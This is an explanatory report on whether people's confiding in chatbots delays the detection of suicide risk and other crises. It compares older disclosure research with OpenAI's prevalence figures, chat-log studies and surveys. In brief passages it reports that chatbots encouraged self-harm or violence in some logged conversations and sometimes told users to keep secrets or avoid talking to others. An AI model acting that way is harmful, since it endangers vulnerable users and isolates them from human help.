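# When people confide in chatbots: what happens to the early detection of suicide risk, abuse and misconduct

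## How did other people learn of a hidden crisis before chatbots?

Early detection of a crisis means that a person able to help learns of it before serious harm is done. Suicide risk, abuse, planned violence and wrongdoing at work tend to stay hidden, so early detection has depended heavily on the person in trouble, or someone who knew, telling another person. Many people now type the same things into general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which their makers did not design as health services. A friend who hears about suicidal thoughts can ring a doctor, but a conversation with a chatbot ordinarily stays between the user and the company. Whether crises now come to light later than they used to depends partly on how well people detected them before chatbots, and that earlier record is poor.

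Detection takes three steps: the person tells someone or shows signs, the listener recognises the danger, and the listener acts. Suppose a student tells her flatmate that she can't see the point of going on. He might miss the danger because he puts it down to exam stress, or recognise it but not act because he has promised to keep it to himself. In both cases, nobody who could help finds out.

In suicide prevention, a gatekeeper is someone whose everyday role lets them notice trouble and pass it on, such as a teacher, a family doctor or a manager. Gatekeepers matter outside suicide too, as when teachers pass on suspicions of child abuse or tips from colleagues expose fraud. A school counsellor who learns that a pupil is in trouble can give the pupil a helpline number or telephone the pupil's parents. With chatbots, these two options are called referral and escalation. In referral, the chatbot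 advises the user to contact a person or service, but nobody outside the chat is told, so the user has to make the contact. In escalation, the company tells someone outside the chat, such as a parent, a contact the user has chosen, or the police.

The chain is easiest to examine for suicide, because researchers have spent decades asking people with suicidal ideation (thoughts of killing oneself, with or without a plan) whom they told.

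### How many people told anyone

The largest count, *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* by Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, pooled 94 studies with just over a million participants. It estimated that 45.9% of people who had thought about, planned or attempted suicide had told another person. Results varied so widely between studies that the team calculated a new study of the same kind could find a figure anywhere between 12% and 82%. After they excluded outliers, the remaining 33 studies gave almost the same average (45.6%) and a narrower expected range of 36% to 56%.

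Estimates vary partly because studies cover different periods, and people who have had longer to tell someone are more likely to have done so. *Most people thinking about suicide don't tell anyone*, Hallford's article about the same project for general readers, puts the share who had told someone at 38% for suicidal thoughts or behaviour within the past month. That figure is more useful for early detection than a lifetime one, because a lifetime survey counts a man as having told someone even if he told his sister two years after the crisis and nobody detected it at the time.

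Individual surveys fall on both sides of the average. *Suicidal ideation disclosure* (2019) reports on 1,616 Australian adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Of these, 39% had told no one, 47% had told an informal source such as family or friends, and 42% had told a health professional; many had told both. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* reports that 48% had told no one, and that adults with few social contacts were more likely to have stayed silent. Those adults also had fewer people around them who might have noticed signs without being told. Teenagers already in treatment seem more likely to tell someone. In a small clinical sample described in *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors*, 57 of the 76 adolescents who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told at least one person.

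Hallford and his co-authors found that people confided in family members more often than in friends or professionals, though the studies did not allow a direct comparison.

People who later died by suicide had told others less often than people in community samples. Hallford found no documented evidence that close to 60% of them had told anyone, though some may have told a friend who never mentioned it. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019) reported a similar figure in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, which covered 71 studies that recorded whether people expressed suicidal ideation and whether they later died by suicide. About 60% of those who died had not expressed it when assessed, and the share was nearer 78% outside psychiatric settings. Follow-up averaged 9.1 years in the studies that followed people forward, and many of those people may have had nothing to express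 when asked. The figures therefore do not show that people concealed suicidal thoughts in their final weeks.

### Denial to clinicians and therapists

Obegi's review of 22 papers, *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (2021), concluded that about half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the week or month before. Among people who made an attempt, the figure was about 30%.

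Stacey Freedenthal, a social work scholar and therapist, gives a higher figure, two-thirds, in Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025). She explains that the figures differ because the original review did not weight its studies by the number of people in them. The higher figure probably comes from *Rates of denying suicide ideation proximate to death by suicide* (Berman, 2022), a re-analysis in the same journal as Obegi's review. Suppose, for example, that one study covers 20 deaths and finds that 30% had denied suicidal thoughts, while another covers 180 deaths and finds 70%. Averaging the two percentages gives 50%, but counting the people gives 132 out of 200, or 66%. Weighting is the better way to estimate a share of people, but it also lets one or two large studies dominate the result, including anything unusual about their hospitals. "Half to two-thirds" is a reasonable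 summary of the evidence.

Both figures leave out people whom no clinician asked. They also don't distinguish concealment from honest answers. Suicidal thoughts can come and go quickly, so some people who said no were not having them when asked.

Surveys show that many people hide suicidal thoughts from the professionals treating them. McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022), in *Non-disclosing youth*, surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and had seen a mental health professional within the past year. They found that 39% had never told that professional about the thoughts. The participants were recruited through Facebook advertisements and 84% were female, so the exact figure may differ for young men. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, found similar rates in two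 online samples of American adults, where 38% and 37% of those who had been suicidal had at some time kept it from a clinician. An article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites work by Blanchard and Farber in which 31% of therapy patients had lied to or misled their therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once.

Rates of concealment differ greatly between countries. In *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had ever had suicidal thoughts whether they had denied or concealed them from a doctor or clinician. In Taiwan 7.2% said yes, compared with 48.2% in the United States, so American figures are a poor guide to other countries. Part of that gap could come from how often people see a clinician who asks, since people who never see a clinician cannot conceal anything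 from one.

People also sometimes disclose only part of a crisis. In *Initial Suicide‐Related Disclosure Characteristics, Motivations, and Outcomes Based on Sexual Orientation*, 21.6% of participants had told someone about suicidal thoughts while hiding a plan or an attempt, so their listeners did not know how serious the crisis was.

Before ChatGPT existed, people were already telling software things that they withheld from a person. In *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021), Obegi told Psychiatric News about a study in which people reported suicidal thoughts through an app and then took part in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Nearly 60% of them denied the thoughts on the telephone. Some may have felt better by then, but the presence of a human voice seems a likelier explanation than a change of mood in more than half of them within a day. Obegi blamed the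 denials on the way professionals ask.

### Why people kept quiet

Hallford lists shame, fear of rejection, worry about burdening others, and the belief that nothing can be done as reasons people hide suicidal thoughts. Freedenthal adds another from her own life. At 25 she wrote her parents a suicide note, which they never had to read, telling them she had deliberately kept her thoughts secret. She reasoned that they could not blame themselves if they had known nothing. She also says that some people keep quiet because they do not want anyone to stop them.

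Some people also hide a crisis because they fear what the listener will do. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist explained why in short written answers. Seventy percent named practical consequences outside therapy, above all being put in hospital against their will, which many expected even for mild thoughts. Shame was the second most common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospital were reduced or controlled. In Levy and colleagues' two samples, by contrast, embarrassment was the most common reason, at a little over 70% in each. In the younger sample, not wanting to be lectured or judged came second.

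The findings probably disagree less than they seem to. Levy's respondents ticked reasons on a list, and the totals combine suicidal thoughts with depression, abuse and sexual assault, where being sent to hospital is a less obvious risk. The therapy clients wrote in their own words, and only about suicide. For suicide, then, fear of consequences deserves at least as much weight as shame. The same fear would lead some people to avoid a chatbot that alerted others.

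In the survey of young Australians, 133 of the 191 who had not told their clinician said they worried that the clinician would not keep it confidential. Two-thirds of the whole sample said that a guarantee of confidentiality would make them more likely to talk. This is a problem for early detection, because the promise that gets a person to speak is a promise not to alert anyone else. A clinician who breaks it may help this patient but discourage the next disclosure.

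Sixty-one of those 191 young people said they stayed silent because nobody asked. *Are you having thoughts of suicide*, a survey of 306 undergraduates with a history of suicidal thoughts, found that only 63% could remember anyone ever asking them that question.

### What listeners did with what they heard

Among gatekeepers, doctors have the best-documented record, and it is not good. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*, a review of research on general practice, found that staff did not routinely ask all patients about suicidal thoughts and usually rated those they did assess as low risk. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, a Swedish study, examined hospital and specialist records of care for physical illness among people who had died by suicide. Records from the last two years of life mentioned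 suicidality for only 24% of them, even counting a passing wish to die. About a third had seen a doctor for a physical complaint in their last month, and the notes for most of them contained no assessment of suicide risk.

Inattention explains only part of this, because suicidal ideation is a weak predictor of suicide even when a patient tells a doctor about it. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found suicidal ideation in 76% of emergency presentations to a general psychiatry service, and it had very little connection with who later died. In the long-term studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled, 1.7% of people who expressed suicidal ideation later died by suicide. Doctors are right to take every such patient seriously, but they cannot tell from suicidal ideation alone which patients are in the greatest danger.

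Friends and relatives hear more than doctors do, but they often don't pass it on. Of the 191 young Australians who had told their clinician nothing, 111 had told somebody else. McGillivray and colleagues note that family and friends often say they lack the confidence and skill to respond.

Telling someone about suicidal thoughts probably does lead to help, on average, though the evidence is weaker than the advice to "just talk" implies. ANU Reporter's *Why don't we talk about suicide* describes LifeTrack, a three-year Australian study of 842 people, whose early findings link telling a trusted person with a greater likelihood of entering professional care. This is a correlation, and people willing to tell a friend may simply be more willing to see a doctor too. *Disclosure of suicidal thoughts and behaviors* covers 204 people who had told someone. Those who disclosed an attempt, and so were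 no longer being detected early, were more likely to seek professional help afterwards than those who disclosed only thoughts.

Phil Batterham, who leads LifeTrack, told ANU Reporter that a disclosure that goes badly can put a person off trying again. The 1,616 Australian adults rated psychologists and counsellors as the most helpful listeners, and parents and hospital staff as the least helpful. Gatekeeper programmes try to prevent bad responses by training parents, teachers and others to ask directly and respond without panic. McGillivray and colleagues report from earlier research that this kind of training makes clinicians more comfortable and confident about asking, but that doesn't show that more people in danger are noticed in time.

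### The past that chatbots should be compared with

Before chatbots, about half of people with suicidal thoughts told nobody, and half to two-thirds of those who died by suicide had denied such thoughts to a clinician shortly before. Many who did speak told someone who missed the danger or kept it private. These findings come from different groups of people, so their rates can't be multiplied together to give an overall rate of detection, but they show that it was nowhere near 100%. When someone dies and only a chatbot knew of the danger, we therefore can't assume that a mother, a friend or a doctor would otherwise have known.

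The effect of a chatbot therefore depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Someone who would have told no one loses no chance of detection by confiding in ChatGPT. Someone who would have told her sister does lose a chance, though the sister might not have recognized the crisis or acted on it. The older surveys cannot show which case is more common, because people who choose to confide in a chatbot may be unusually secretive, lonely or ready to talk, and the answer would differ for each group.

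## How many people tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts and other crises?

The best-known estimate comes from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (an abnormally elated or agitated state), and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

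Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) used that number to arrive at 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and 0.15% of those would be 1.8 million.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, of 800 million | People, of 1.2 billion, if the rate has held |
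|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the rate has stayed the same. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) raised the number of weekly users to 900 million but gave no new rate, and there seems to be no newer one. ChatGPT has gained hundreds of millions of users since October 2025, and they may use it differently. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods developed, and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. A higher rate wouldn't by itself show that more people were confiding in ChatGPT.

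The 0.15% counts only people who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, so it probably leaves out someone who writes only that life feels pointless. The 0.05% figure for messages uses a wider definition that includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation without a plan. Dividing one figure by the other therefore won't show how many such messages a typical person in crisis sends.

The three user figures also cannot be added together, because some people show more than one kind of sign. The combined total could range from 0.15% of users, if the groups overlapped as much as possible, to 0.37%, or nearly 3 million of the original 800 million, if they did not overlap at all.

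OpenAI tested its new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and software judged that 91% of the answers met the company's standards. OpenAI had chosen examples likely to produce bad answers, and it said that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. ABC7 Bay Area misread this test when it also reported that, by OpenAI's own admission, ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. For the same reason, taking 9% of 1.2 million people does not show how many people ChatGPT failed.

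### Why rare conversations are hard to count

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sensitive conversation and asked outside experts to review its definitions. Because nobody could read the conversations of 800 million people each week, it used a classifier, which is software that scores messages for signs of danger and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people in danger but also flags more people who aren't.

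When a behavior is rare, a small change in a classifier's false alarm rate can greatly change the estimate of how common it is. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users write about planning suicide, and that a classifier catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, it produces 1,350 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, for an apparent rate of 0.23%. If it wrongly flags one in a hundred, the apparent rate rises to 1.1%, though the true rate is still 0.15%.

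OpenAI acknowledged this problem in a footnote and said it had to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. But it didn't give error rates in the announcement or explain whether it had corrected its estimates for mistakes, so the real figure could be higher or lower than 0.15%.

A classifier may correctly flag a conversation in which the user has not disclosed suicidal thoughts. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs a classifier that looks for possible suicidal ideation and for fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner appears with details of human support. Including fiction makes sense for this purpose, since some people describe their own thoughts through a character and an unnecessary banner does little harm. But a count of the flags would also include people who were only writing fiction. Anthropic's account gives no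 rate, and OpenAI's announcement does not explain how its estimate treats fiction or users who are worried about a friend.

### Why the weekly rate can't be divided by the rate of suicidal thoughts

In the United States, 5.2% of adults, about 13.2 million people, reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, according to a national survey that *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites. Dividing OpenAI's 0.15% by this 5.2% does not give the share of suicidal people who tell ChatGPT, though the result is roughly 3%. The most important of several reasons is that the survey covers a year and OpenAI's figure covers only one week.

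OpenAI has not said how many people appear in its count week after week, so its weekly figure can't be converted into a yearly one. In a fixed group of users where 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share over a year would also be 0.15% if they were always the same people. If they were different people every week, it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%, which is more than the share of American adults who report serious suicidal thoughts in a year. For 800 million users, the yearly total could be from 1.2 million to about 62 million people.

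Converting the survey figure into a weekly one requires an assumption about how long suicidal thoughts last. If the adults in that 5.2% had such thoughts in four weeks of the year on average, about 0.4% of all adults would have them in any given week, and OpenAI's 0.15% would correspond to more than a third of them. If the thoughts were present for half the year, the weekly figure would be 2.6%, and OpenAI's rate would correspond to about 6% of them. OpenAI's figure is therefore consistent with either a large minority of suicidal people telling ChatGPT or very few doing so.

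The two figures in those sums also cover different people and measure different things. ChatGPT's users live in many countries, and some are teenagers, for whom the rates are much higher. In 2023, 20% of American high school students who answered a national survey had seriously considered suicide, and just under 10% had attempted it, according to *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*. The adult survey covers serious thoughts of suicide, whereas OpenAI's figure counts only users who show signs of planning or intent. The survey figure also comes from people's answers about themselves, while OpenAI's comes from a classifier run on whatever users happened to type.

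A breakdown by country and age would remove some of this uncertainty, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include one. It also has no data on outcomes, so readers can't tell how many of the people counted in the 0.15% called a helpline, were already seeing a psychiatrist, or died.

Counts of harm can therefore vary enormously depending on how researchers use OpenAI's figures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. It looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage them. The harm count for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of it came from general reports, including OpenAI's statement about users with signs of suicidal ideation. After the researchers removed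 those reports and the duplicates, three individual cases remained, with a harm count of four. Four is probably far too low, because the database includes only reported cases, but the larger range is not based on thousands of known injuries.

### What OpenAI has published about teenagers

OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. Teenagers use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

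Time spent is a poor guide to disclosure, because a girl can take less than a minute to tell ChatGPT that she wants to die. Averages also hide the heaviest users. Scientific American reported a Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT, so even a small percentage of them can be a large group. In a country with ten million teenage users, 2% would be 200,000 people.

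The Reuters story gives no rate for conversations about suicide. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reported earlier that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a single week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. That figure doesn't show how many also discuss suicide, because it would include a boy who asks for help with chemistry on Monday and writes about suicidal thoughts on Thursday. Applying the 0.15% for all ages to teenagers would be a guess.

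### What independent researchers found in chat logs

Outside researchers can read some chatbot conversations in public collections, though these are unlikely to be typical. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a classifier to search 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from one such collection, WildChat. They counted 0.21% of the conversations under a strict definition, which required a real person asking for help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% under a broad one, which included any conversation where mental health came up, even in passing.

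The strict figure is close to OpenAI's 0.15% only by coincidence. McBain and colleagues counted conversations, under a definition that includes asking how to cope with mild anxiety, whereas OpenAI counted people who showed signs of planning suicide. McBain's team did score the severity of distress, but neither of their headline figures is a rate of crises. The paper's abstract presents it as a study of adolescents, although the reported analysis does not separate users by age.

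The team checked the classifier against human judgments of 370 conversations, so its weaknesses are easier to see than those of OpenAI's system. The classifier flagged 87% of the conversations that people had judged to be about mental health and correctly left 95% of the rest unflagged. Of its flags, 67% were right (its positive predictive value), so one in three was wrong.

Given those error rates, much of the 4.90% could be false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of unrelated conversations would produce about 31,000 false flags in a collection of this size, and the broad definition counted only 30,394 conversations in total. But the broad figure can't simply be dismissed as error, because the check was small and used a yes-or-no label that may not match the broad definition exactly.

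Anthropic found that WildChat conversations lean towards casual and creative use, and that questions that worked well on WildChat sometimes gave misleading results with Claude's users. People who knew that strangers could read their conversations would also have good reason to write about suicide elsewhere.

Other researchers have studied chat logs from people selected for more troubled or intimate use. These logs show what disclosures look like but can't be used to estimate how common they are. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined conversations donated by users of companion chatbots, which people use for company rather than tasks. Suicidal thoughts were among the topics on which those users revealed the most about themselves.

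*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports 69 messages in which participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of such cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The study concerned people drawn into delusions with a chatbot, so those percentages are weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

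The same logs are one of the few sources on people telling chatbots about violence. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 33.3% in one place and 17% in another. The 17% may be an error, because it is so close to the rate of discouragement. The logs can't be used to estimate how many of ChatGPT's or Claude's users describe plans to hurt someone, and OpenAI's October 2025 estimates don't cover violence, abuse or wrongdoing at work.

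### How often people ask for personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a much wider range of problems. The company took a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, users asked for guidance about what to do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

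*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an earlier study of about a million ChatGPT conversations, which found that 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic's 6% figure for Claude includes people asking whether to accept a job, and relationship questions alone make up only about 0.7% of the Claude conversations. The difference between 1.9% and 6% therefore doesn't mean that Claude's users are three times as likely to confide.

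Some of those conversations must involve abuse at home or misconduct at work, but the published categories don't separate them. A woman asking whether to leave a husband who hits her would fall under relationships, along with a man asking how to reply to a date. Anthropic searched for people asking what they should do, so it could also have missed people in serious trouble who didn't ask for guidance, such as someone who typed "I can't go on."

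### What surveys of adults add

Surveys can reach people who use any chatbot, or none, but recent ones mostly ask about something broader than suicide. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reported a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 American adults. For depression, 36% thought chatbots did more to hurt than help the people who turned to them, 17% thought they did more to help, and 33% were unsure. For loneliness, 39% thought they did more to hurt and 19% thought they did more to help.

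These are opinions about other people's use, and low approval doesn't imply low use. Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support, yet they are also the most likely to think chatbots do lonely people more harm than good (49% think so).

Surveys that ask people about their own chatbot use give larger numbers than OpenAI's. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had ever used a chatbot for mental health advice. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults about similar support. But "mental health advice" can mean anything from exam nerves to a suicide plan, and someone who asked once in 2023 counts the same as someone who asks every night.

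A better survey would ask people who had recently had suicidal thoughts whom they told, and include chatbots among the possible answers. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, adding chatbots to a standard questionnaire about where people would look for help. They wrote that the rate at which people intend to seek such help from chatbots is unknown. Their own study can't be used to estimate a rate for the population because it had 58 participants, all with significant depression or anxiety. It also asked what people intended to do, which may differ from what they do in a crisis.

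### What only the companies can count

OpenAI and the other companies hold records that could answer several of the open questions. They could estimate from account histories how many people return to the subject of suicide, and for how many weeks. They could also break the figures down by country and estimated age and publish the totals without identifying anyone. The most useful figure for early detection might be the time between a user's first sign of danger and the first warning to another person, if there was one.

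When OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by Torney and Radesky, called for evidence that its protections worked. They wanted to know, among other things, how many teenagers had accounts linked to a parent's and how many the company failed to recognise as teenagers. A rate of suicidal conversations among known teenagers would leave out any teenager the system had taken for an adult.

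Anthropic has begun letting outsiders study its data. In spring 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of Claude conversations. The company believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. They looked at how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it, and how much time it saves programmers, but none was about crises.

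To protect users' privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received categories and percentages. Anthropic noted that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. This problem would be worse for suicidal thoughts, which people often express indirectly.

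Chat records also can't show what users did afterwards unless they mention it. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from friends, family, professionals or digital sources. Some of the other 78% may have done so without telling Claude. The company acknowledged that transcripts could not show whom people would have asked if Claude had not been available, and proposed interviewing users after their conversations to learn more about what happened next.

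## Do people who confide in a chatbot tell other people less?

Displacement happens when someone tells a chatbot about a problem instead of telling a person. Suppose a student tells ChatGPT that he has been thinking about killing himself. If he would have told his brother and now doesn't, the chatbot has displaced a disclosure. If he would have told nobody, his family know no less than they would have anyway. The chat could also work as a rehearsal, helping him find the words to tell his brother, who might otherwise never have known.

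All of these look the same in the chat log. Laura Reiley, whose daughter died by suicide, believes that a chatbot kept her daughter from confiding in others, but nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have studied the question indirectly, through surveys, trials of chatbot use and counts of calls to crisis lines.

### What young people hide

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports on a survey by RAND, an American research organisation. In November 2025 RAND asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The survey found that 19.2% had, and that 42.8% of those users did so at least monthly. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) gives 13.1% for a similar survey a year earlier. It also notes that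 19.8% of young people had received counselling from a mental health professional, about the same share as had used chatbots for advice in the 2025 survey.

Most users (63.3%) had told nobody that they used a chatbot for this, but some of them may still have told someone about their distress. A girl might tell her mother about her panic attacks and leave out that she had asked ChatGPT about them first. Users who did mention the chatbot may also have hidden their distress, like a boy who tells his friends that he gets advice from ChatGPT without mentioning that he wants to die. The share of users who hid their distress from everyone could therefore be well below 63.3%, or above it.

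Young users who mentioned the chatbot to anyone more often told friends than trusted adults. According to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026), 28.0% had told friends and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Few adults would therefore know there were chats to ask about.

The RAND team also found that chatbot use was more common among young people who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months. If chatbots simply replaced doctors, it should have been less common. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 3.03. (Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. If 16% of those who had not talked to a doctor used chatbots, an odds ratio of 1.89 would mean that about 26% of those who had talked to one did.)

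This is evidence against the simplest kind of displacement, but it doesn't rule out others. More distressed young people have more reason both to see a doctor and to ask a chatbot, and the team adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex and region but not for distress. A troubled girl could also see her doctor but tell only the chatbot about her worst problems. The answers don't show which came first, because the two questions covered different periods, with the chatbot question covering any use ever.

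The survey also has some common weaknesses. Only 58.4% of the 1,727 people invited completed it, and the results for users come from roughly 200 respondents.

### Do chatbot users see therapists less?

In October 2025, Ueda and colleagues asked 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 about this directly, using a commercial online panel with quotas for sex, age, race and ethnicity. The sample isn't nationally representative, and people who answer online surveys for money may be unusually comfortable with AI. About 35% said they used AI in a typical week to discuss or deal with mental health concerns.

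Family and friends remained the usual choices for support. Respondents could pick up to three sources they normally turned to, and nearly 60% (1,078) picked family, with almost as many (1,046) picking friends. The paper describes these as the people respondents would turn to first, but the two counts add up to more than the whole sample, so they must include some second and third choices. Nineteen percent (343) picked general AI tools.

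Among 511 AI users who had at some time seen a mental health professional, 28.4% said they had seen professionals less often since they began using AI for support, 57.3% reported no change, and 14.3% said they had seen them more often.

| AI users who had ever seen a professional | Number | Fewer visits | More visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently seeing one | 172 | 15.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 8.6% |
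| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 14.7% |

The first two rows divide the 511 people by whether they were still in treatment, and the last two divide the same people by how much they used AI.

Of the 145 people who reported fewer visits, 118 were no longer in therapy. Some may have left because a chatbot seemed good enough, but others may have finished a course of therapy before they started using ChatGPT, in which case the chatbot did not cause the drop. Among people still in treatment, more reported an increase in visits than a decrease.

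The results are more worrying for heavy users, who discussed their mental health with AI for long periods on several days a week. Half of them reported fewer visits. People who had thought about suicide in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for other characteristics. But this part of the survey included only 83 heavy users, and their heavy use may have been a result of losing a therapist rather than the cause.

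A visit also doesn't always involve disclosure. The surveys of therapy patients showed that a man can see his psychologist every week and never mention suicide. Ueda's team did not ask whether people now told their friends or relatives less, but found that people with no close confidant were no more likely than others to use AI for support. Many users therefore had somebody they could have told. Displacement requires such a person, but the finding doesn't show that users would have confided in them.

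When respondents imagined having suicidal thoughts, they rated seeking help from a professional about two points higher on a seven-point scale than seeking it from AI. Heavy users rated the two about equally for ordinary mental health concerns, but even they preferred a professional for suicidal thoughts. This is mildly reassuring, but people in a crisis don't always do what they favour in a questionnaire.

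### Why people with serious problems chose a chatbot

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, studied people at higher risk. They used software to find 2,008 Reddit posts that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress, and read a selection of them closely. They then based survey questions on the patterns they found and put them to 202 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

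Everyone in the survey had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. They had also experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency or inpatient psychiatric care, or symptoms of a diagnosed mental health condition. Just over half (51.5%) had wished to be dead or thought about killing themselves. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication, or both.

The participants ticked every reason they had for using AI for emotional support. Among the answers were:

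- not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%)
- worry that talking to someone would lead to judgment or misunderstanding (53.0%)
- having no one they trusted to talk to (40.1%)
- wanting professional support but being unable to afford it (30.7%)
- fear of what might happen if they told a professional (21.3%).

Not wanting to be a burden was also the reason people most often called the most important. At least 22% of participants must have ticked it without saying that they had no one to trust, because the two percentages differ by that much. These people apparently had someone to trust but chose not to worry them. One participant feared being admitted to hospital because nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease.

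Worrying about burdening someone implies having a particular person in mind, but it doesn't show that the chatbot replaced a conversation with them. Hallford lists the same worry among the reasons people hid suicidal thoughts before they had chatbots. Someone who doesn't want to upset his mother may tell ChatGPT what he would otherwise have told her, or what he would never have told her.

One question asked participants whether AI substituted for some support that they would otherwise seek from another person or a professional. Of those receiving no care, 81% agreed, as did 56% of those in care, or roughly 63% of the whole sample. This is probably the best direct sign of displacement so far, but it can't be used to estimate how often displacement happens, because "some support" could mean one conversation about a bad day, and people are poor judges of what they would have done without chatbots.

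A smaller group, 16.3%, said AI was their only source of mental health support. Seventy percent of them had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 48% of the others. If people who rely only on AI get worse, nobody else is likely to notice. Varadarajan and colleagues could not tell whether AI had replaced other support or filled in where there was none.

Their survey also contains signs that some people use chatbots to rehearse for conversations with others. One participant, who had therapy twice a week, used AI to work out the core problem beforehand because doing this in therapy took up most of the session. But 14.4% said a chatbot had at some point discouraged them from talking to other people or suggested keeping something secret.

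Evidence from interviews is similarly mixed. *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025) describes people who told chatbots things they didn't feel comfortable telling anyone else, sometimes including their therapist. Some used chatbots alongside therapy, while others used them in place of therapy they could not afford or did not trust.

### Trials of chatbots and social life

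Surveys can't separate the effect of using a chatbot from differences between the people who choose to use one and those who don't. Randomized trials can, but they have mostly measured loneliness or time spent with other people. Neither measures disclosure, since people can be less lonely or spend every evening with their family without confiding in anyone.

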